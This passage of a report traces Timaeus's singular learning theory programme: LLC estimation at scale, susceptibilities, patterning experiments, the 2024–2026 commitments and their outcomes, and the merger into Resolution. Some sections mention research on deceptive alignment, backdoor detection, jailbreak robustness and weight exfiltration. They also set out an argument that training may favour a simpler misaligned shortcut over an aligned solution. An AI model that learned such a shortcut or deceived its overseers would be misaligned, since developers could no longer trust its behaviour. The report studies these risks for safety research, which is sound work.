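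Carroll and colleagues then checked the two quantities. The gap in loss shrank as M increased, as expected. The estimated LLC of the memorising models rose with M and passed that of ridge at about the point where models began to approach ridge first. But it unexpectedly stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, perhaps because the models memorised imperfectly. The researchers could measure the LLC only for fully trained models, so their value for ridge came from models trained on very many tasks, not from the temporary ridge solution.

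The last row of the table is harder to explain. For any finite number of tasks, memorising has the lower loss, so with enough data the posterior must eventually prefer it. Yet the transformers with 362 or more tasks never switched from ridge to memorising. Carroll and colleagues suggested several possible reasons, including too little training, limited capacity, or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference, but reached no conclusion. They described an "as-yet-unknown principle" that resembles the Bayesian one. Timaeus was less careful in its report. It wrote that SLT "explains" which method the model adopts and that memorising eventually becomes "too costly to learn", although the formula sets no such limit.

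Timaeus also cited related work on transformers that sort lists, in which the LLC revealed stages that matched changes in the models' behaviour and circuits.

### Timaeus's caveat and Kosoy's assessment

Timaeus qualified the first claim, saying that validating the science did not yet establish that the techniques "will scale to frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters", or that the understanding "will materialize in a positive difference for safety".

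Vanessa Kosoy expressed doubts about the central place of phase transitions and about the two gaps in SLT in her assessment for LessWrong's review of posts from 2023. She also admired the agenda of Hoogland and colleagues for trying to understand deep learning "head on" with a powerful mathematical tool, and for balancing theory with experiment. She thought a theory of generalisation might help specify how an AI system could infer human values from behaviour.

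Kosoy suggested ways to fill both gaps. To link Bayesian inference to SGD, which Carroll and colleagues also found difficult, researchers could study a practical sampling algorithm and look for a geometric quantity that controls how quickly it converges. To explain the special properties of neural networks, they could try to relate an architecture's learning coefficient to another measure of simplicity that they can justify independently. With both pieces, Kosoy wrote, SLT would become the theory of deep learning and maybe of learning in general. The 2024 papers gave examples of SGD behaving somewhat like Bayesian inference, but they did not supply either of the missing pieces.

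### Scaling to billions of parameters

For its second claim, Timaeus described three obstacles to estimating the LLC in large models and how it had dealt with them.

Sampling needs more memory than training, but Timaeus found the extra memory manageable with the standard techniques for training large models, which split the data or the model across many chips. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

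Timaeus had feared that larger models would need far more samples. But it reported that a few hundred samples from a handful of sampling runs often gave consistent results even for large models, which it called "a remarkable empirical fact".

The sampler has settings that ordinary training does not, such as the amount of noise and the strength of the pull towards the trained parameters. Trying every combination takes too much compute in a large model. Timaeus borrowed a technique from RMSProp, a training algorithm that adjusts each parameter's step size according to how large its recent gradients have been. This improved the results and made them less sensitive to the settings.

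The second finding is less surprising than it sounds, because the estimate depends only on an average loss, so the sampler does not have to map every direction in parameter space. For a simple bowl-shaped minimum with d parameters, the rescaled excess loss has a mean of d/2 and a standard deviation of √(d/2), so its relative spread is √(2/d). With a million parameters this is about 0.14%, and it falls as the model grows. Independent samples from a large model should therefore agree closely. They can still all be wrong, for instance if every run is too short to explore the region or uses steps that are too large.

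Outsiders had little to check the claim against. Timaeus named no model with billions of parameters in the report and gave no estimates from one. The published comparisons with exact values had gone no further since its July 2024 proposal.

Rohan Hitchcock and Hoogland provided more public evidence in July 2025 with *From Global to Local*, which compared five sampling methods on linear networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. All five could give accurate average estimates at some step size, but the original method often broke down numerically at the step sizes where its average error was smallest. The RMSProp version stayed accurate over a wider range and failed obviously when the steps were too large, which is useful when the right answer is unknown. Hitchcock and Hoogland saw similar advantages in a four-layer language model, where they could judge only whether the estimates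 were stable.

They also removed the mismatch between global and local values in Furman and Lau's test. They used newer mathematics to calculate the exact LLC at more typical solutions of small linear networks, with up to about 10,000 parameters. The original method was accurate at these points. The RMSProp version, the remedy Timaeus had adopted, gave estimates that varied less but were consistently too high. At the solutions with the smallest LLC, the original method's estimates were too low.

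There is also no proof that any of these samplers should work. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. With two or more layers, its gradient can grow faster than linearly with distance, which violates the assumptions of the standard convergence proofs. Simple versions of the algorithm can then diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland called the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem, which makes it harder to carry out Kosoy's suggestion of building a theory around a sampling algorithm. In a 2026 revision, they still gave 100 million parameters as the size of the largest language models whose training researchers had studied using changes in the LLC.

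Hoogland led Timaeus, so the benchmark was not an independent test. In the interview with Filan, he mentioned outside work by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, who had found a clean relationship between the LLC and the size of the task a network had to memorise. Their finding supports using the LLC to measure memorisation, but not the claim about billions of parameters.

### From training data to behaviour

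Timaeus's third claim was that it now had a clearer route to safety. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out the argument. They described a chain with four links:

1. The training data contain patterns, and together with the network's architecture they determine the loss landscape.
2. The landscape and the training algorithm determine the path that training takes.
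3. This path determines which internal algorithms the network acquires.
4. The internal algorithms determine how the network behaves in new situations.

Most alignment methods act only at the start of this chain. Developers fine-tune a model on chosen examples, or use people's preferences to reward some answers over others, and hope that the right internal structure results. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a widely used system is safe.

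They used the free energy formula to describe another danger. Even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest loss, a simpler but misaligned solution can have lower free energy when there are few enough training samples. For a hypothetical model trained on a trillion samples, a shortcut whose LLC is lower by a million would have lower free energy if its loss were higher by less than about 0.00003. A shortcut that fails only in very rare situations could meet that condition.

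Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept and cited Carroll and colleagues' experiment as a sign that training can behave this way. That experiment also shows why the argument cannot predict the outcome by itself. The simpler solution worked on new tasks, but further training replaced it with memorisation. Whether a preference for low complexity helps or harms also depends on whether the intended behaviour is simpler than a shortcut. Applying the formula to a real alignment problem would require the loss and LLC of both solutions, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues measured neither.

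They proposed work in two directions. "Reading" means inferring a network's internal structure with mathematically grounded tools. "Writing", which they also called patterning, means learning to choose training data for the structure it will produce. Reinforcement learning makes both harder because the model's own actions help determine the data it learns from.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also considered two objections. The first was that trial and error may be enough, as it has been for most progress in machine learning. They replied that engineers built the first steam engines this way, but needed thermodynamics for safety once they pushed the engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. The second was that the necessary understanding may be out of reach. They granted that this was quite plausible, but pointed to recent success in finding interpretable structure in large language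 models. Neither reply shows that SLT in particular can supply the understanding.

Hoogland told Filan that developmental interpretability was now only one part of the wider programme. Researchers could also study how the geometry around a single snapshot of a model changes with the data. This approach does not depend on phase transitions, and it might reveal when a model processes unfamiliar inputs differently.

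### Commitments for 2025

Timaeus planned two projects with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The first, singular psychometrics, would use SLT to tell whether a model passes a test by memorising or by generalising. The second, on weight exfiltration (the theft of a model's parameters), would look for theoretical limits on how far a model can be compressed, since a thief has less data to move if the model compresses well.

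These were the main commitments with dates:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Within a few months | Publish papers on the exact links between data, loss landscape, training and algorithms in simple classes of models |
| By April 2025 | Complete the initial projects on singular psychometrics and weight exfiltration |
| Around April 2025 | Complete a study of susceptibilities, a finer measure of how a model responds to changes in its data |
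| During 2025 | Develop new techniques for discovering circuits |
| During 2025 | Apply its methods to models with tens of billions of parameters, and possibly hundreds of billions |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models |

Timaeus committed most firmly to completing the April projects and scaling up its methods, which it wrote that it "will" do. It only "expected" new techniques for circuit discovery, and it described the safety improvements as a goal. Those improvements were to come from studying how easily jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and backdoors can defeat a model's safety training. Timaeus had already proposed much of this work in July 2024. It expected better methods of choosing training data for alignment to take at least two years.

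Timaeus had about $2.5 million for this in 2025, far more than its initial budget of $145,000. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants in January totalling $1,557,000, which Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had recommended. That equals about 62% of the 2025 figure, though the record does not state what period the grants cover. Timaeus said its team had grown from four people to eight and would soon reach up to twelve.

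In January 2025 Timaeus advertised four full-time jobs, for a research lead, two research scientists and a research engineer, paying between $70,000 and $140,000 a year. The research lead would help with the shortage of senior researchers that Timaeus had described a year earlier, and the engineer would scale experiments to models of about 100 billion parameters. The jobs were remote, but Timaeus expected to open an office in Berkeley or London within six months. Applications closed on 13 February and the jobs were to start in April, when the two UK AISI projects were due.

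## What became of the plans, 2025 to 2026

Timaeus does not appear to have published a review of 2025. Among Murfet's posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, the next general announcement after *Timaeus in 2024* is the launch of Resolution in June 2026. Most of the record for this period is in research papers, and the rest is in a short note from August 2026, in which Hoogland closed the project Timaeus had proposed on Manifund two years earlier.

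### Susceptibilities

The main technical advance was the susceptibility, which *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced in April 2025. A refined LLC gives one number for one part of a model. A susceptibility measures roughly how that number would change if the training data shifted slightly. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

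To calculate it, researchers pick a component, such as an attention head, and hold all other weights fixed. Let φ be the rise in loss when only the component's weights move. They then imagine mixing a small fraction h of new data, such as legal text, into the usual data. This changes the loss from L to L + hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the usual data. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ over the local posterior changes with h, divided by nβ, the factor that multiplies the loss in the posterior:

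χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance appears because each parameter setting has a posterior weight proportional to exp(−nβL). Adding hΔL to the loss multiplies that weight by about 1 − nβhΔL, so settings with a high ΔL lose weight. If those settings also tend to have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Researchers can therefore estimate the response from samples around the existing model, without retraining on the changed data.

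The same formula works for a single token in its context. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, then take a negative value as a sign that the head helps predict the token and a positive value as a sign that it hinders the prediction.

They calculated these values for the two-layer language model from the team's earlier studies, then used principal component analysis to find the main directions of variation among the heads. The first direction accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head, and roughly separated the ends of words from their beginnings. The second direction accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The same separation appeared in all four models they trained from different random seeds.

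Baker and colleagues found this grouping from the susceptibilities alone, but could recognise it only because earlier work had identified the circuit. The third direction seemed related to bracket matching, though less clearly. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a group including van Wingerden and Murfet later looked for patterns that nobody had specified beforehand. They mapped 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found clusters for hundreds of patterns in ordinary prose, mathematics and code. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a widely used interpretability tool, had found in a larger model of the same family.

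### Patterning

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a model's structure, researchers can also run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from the structure they want and solve for the data:

dμ = χ dh, so dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here dμ lists the desired changes in the measured quantities, dh lists the changes in the weight given to each kind of data, and χ is now a table of susceptibilities. Its pseudoinverse, χ⁺, gives the smallest change in the data that achieves the target, if any change can. Some structures respond only weakly to the data. A structure that responds with strength 0.01 needs a change fifty times as large as one that responds with strength 0.5.

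Wang and Murfet's first experiment targeted the induction circuit. They scored each training token along the second direction that Baker and colleagues had found, then multiplied the loss weight of the tokens most typical of induction by 0, 1, 2 or 4. They trained four models with each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. The unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two. With a weight of 4, the heads formed earlier and more strongly, and the models often had three.

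The direction of this result is unsurprising, since training does little to teach a model a pattern that no longer affects its loss. Reweighting repeated word pairs by a simple rule might have much the same effect, and comparing the two methods would show how much the susceptibilities add. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. As side effects, all the reweighted models did worse than the unmodified ones on the original data, and removing the induction tokens somewhat changed how the model responded to numbers and parts of words.

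The second experiment is more relevant to alignment, because the training data did not show which solution the researchers wanted. Following earlier work by Li and colleagues, they trained transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. They left out of the training data all strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were incorrectly nested, such as "))((". A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting the parentheses of each kind. Testing a model on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that checks the nesting rejects them.

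Both solutions reach the same loss, so by the free energy formula the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet wanted to shift that balance by raising the LLC of one solution. They measured the susceptibilities of 30 existing models to 1,024 training strings, and looked for strings that affected the two kinds of model differently. The two types that stood out were "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" strings, which have two parentheses too many of one kind. The researchers added thousands of each type to separate copies of the training data, and trained 100 new models on each dataset.

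| Training data | Expected effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Raise the LLC of nesting, so more models count | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Raise the LLC of counting, so more models check nesting | Fell for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

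Both changes moved the models in the intended direction. With extra "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. But the "almost equal" strings worked by making nesting simpler, rather than by making counting more complex as intended. Wang and Murfet suggested that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence that susceptibilities can identify influential data than that researchers can predict the data's effects.

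Researchers also needed examples of both solutions before they could use the method to choose between them. If a large model contains a dangerous structure, they may not have a safe version to measure. The argument also assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions the posterior favours, which Wang and Murfet called a hypothesis. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* still listed as a central open question whether SLT's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

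### Influence functions and compression

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), Kreer, Wu and colleagues used the same sampling method to estimate how much a training example affects a model's answer to a particular query. Their measure is the negative covariance between the loss on the example and the loss on the query. In tests that retrained small image classifiers on different subsets of data, it predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC, a leading method, but it did worse than EK-FAC on Pythia-14M. On Pythia-2.8B, the largest model for which they showed examples, the method linked words to their translations, such as "She" and "elle". They thought retraining tests would take too much compute at that scale.

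In October 2025, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, took up the question behind the planned project on weight exfiltration: how far can anyone compress a model? They proved that, with a suitable code, the extra length needed to describe n data samples grows as λ log n. A less formal argument then connects the LLC to ordinary compression. If a model has d parameters and the loss may rise by ε, the number of bits needed per parameter is roughly

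b ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

Doubling the LLC should therefore double the bits required. To test this, they rounded the weights of Pythia models to fewer and fewer values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values left at that point increased almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98) in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

This gave Timaeus public evidence for its claim to have scaled LLC estimation to billions of parameters. Exact values aren't available for large transformers, so agreement with a separate measure is a useful but indirect check. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Urdshals and colleagues expected a gap between the estimated and true values. They left to future work the precise limits on compression that an analysis of weight theft would need.

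### The August 2026 close-out

The $80,680 that Timaeus received on Manifund was 12% of its request. In an update in early 2025, Timaeus said it had gone straight to the last of its four proposed projects, the understanding-based evaluation, under the name singular psychometrics. It expected to finish by the end of March and to share a final update in April. Hoogland posted that update sixteen months later, with an apology for the delay, and gave these outcomes:

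- **Understanding-based evaluation.** Timaeus never published singular psychometrics. Other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas, including the use of item response theory, which infers the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions from patterns of answers. Hoogland thought this had made the project less valuable. Some of the remaining ideas went into the compressibility paper.
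- **Backdoor detection.** Timaeus did not build a detector. Someone outside the project completed a similar one, successfully, with Bayesian influence functions.
- **Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment.** The conceptual work became the position paper *You Are What You Eat*, and the applied work continued in patterning.
- **Many-shot jailbreaking.** Timaeus did not attempt this project, though it studied related questions in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026).

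Hoogland blamed the shortage of funds and "inevitable changes in priorities". The second reason probably mattered more, because Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025, nearly four times the whole Manifund request, and chose to spend it on other work. Hoogland's explanation for dropping singular psychometrics is also incomplete. Item response theory can improve a test without using any information about the model's internals, but the project was meant to find out whether the LLC can distinguish memorisation from generalisation, and Hoogland reported no answer.

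The close-out also left out a fifth project from the 2024 proposal, which Timaeus had recently begun with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research nonprofit. The project was meant to measure how easily further training could undo safety training in models with about 7 billion parameters.

### Deadlines and scale

Timaeus delivered susceptibilities on time, but missed or dropped most of its other dated goals:

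| Due | Commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Judge whether automated circuit discovery is feasible | Circuit discovery was still a goal in February 2025 |
| End of 2024 | Analyse GPT-2 | Not among the results in *Timaeus in 2024* |
| Early to mid-2025 | Theory papers on data, landscape and algorithms | Murfet and co-authors released two in April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Singular psychometrics | Unpublished |
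| April 2025 | Weight exfiltration | Compressibility paper in October 2025 |
| Around April 2025 | Susceptibilities | Paper in April 2025 |
| During 2025 | Models with tens of billions of parameters | 6.9 billion in 2025, 9 billion in 2026 |
| By February 2026 | Safety improvements for frontier models | None in the close-out |

The figures for scale come from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). The researchers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, also tested whether SLT's measurements identify the parts of a large model that matter. They used standard interpretability methods to find 26 components that help Pythia-1B match brackets. They then compared an LLC estimate for each of the model's 144 components with the effect of disabling it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial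 strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

Ji and colleagues also criticised the sampling method. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. When they kept the samples much closer to the trained model, the Fisher information matrix, which describes ordinary curvature, accounted for the rise in loss to within 0.04%, leaving very little for SLT to add there. However, the wider-ranging sampler tracked the development of one variable used in bracket matching that none of the close-range measures tracked, so it may detect something useful that the theory does not yet explain.

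### The merger into Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from UK AISI's Alignment Team launched a joint nonprofit called Sequent, later renamed Resolution. Research directors have considerable freedom but report to Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden joined the founding team. The two groups already knew each other well. UK AISI had funded the compressibility paper, and Irving had commented on it.

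In its launch post, Resolution said that no theory-focused nonprofit had yet affected "how deep learning works at frontier scale". The founders thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years. They wanted AI systems to do much of the research, but this takes engineering and computing power that small groups struggle to afford. AI companies might also refuse to share their best models with groups that lack strong security. And separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months would have just a handful of exchanges before superintelligence arrives.

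The founders also thought SLT was insufficient by itself. It might show when to intervene in training to influence a model most (the "knobs"), but not how the model should behave (the "settings"). Patterning has the same limitation, because its equation needs a target that must come from elsewhere. The founders hoped to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge, such as having AI systems debate each other. Learning theory could in turn help show whether training can reach the safe outcome that a debate is designed to produce.

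SLT has not yet produced the knobs either. Wang and Murfet changed the data once, at the start of training, so their experiments did not test when to intervene. The founders acknowledged that all of Resolution's research bets could fail, and that AI systems doing research will make some mistakes that are very hard to catch. They also warned that hiring experienced researchers might worsen the shortage of them elsewhere.

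Their first fundraising target was $100 million to $150 million. Resolution then announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. The guaranteed part alone is about 43 times what Timaeus had for 2025, but it will fund other research areas as well as SLT. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder.

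Research on SLT has continued since the merger. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) extends susceptibilities beyond language. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) is closer to the safety applications that Timaeus had promised. It applies patterning to reward models, which score other models' answers during training and can learn to favour superficial qualities such as length. The method changes the weight of each pair of preferred and rejected answers in the training data to target the reward model's losses on the easy, normal and hard parts of a benchmark. These losses measure behaviour, whereas Wang and Murfet had presented patterning as a way to shape a model's internal structure.
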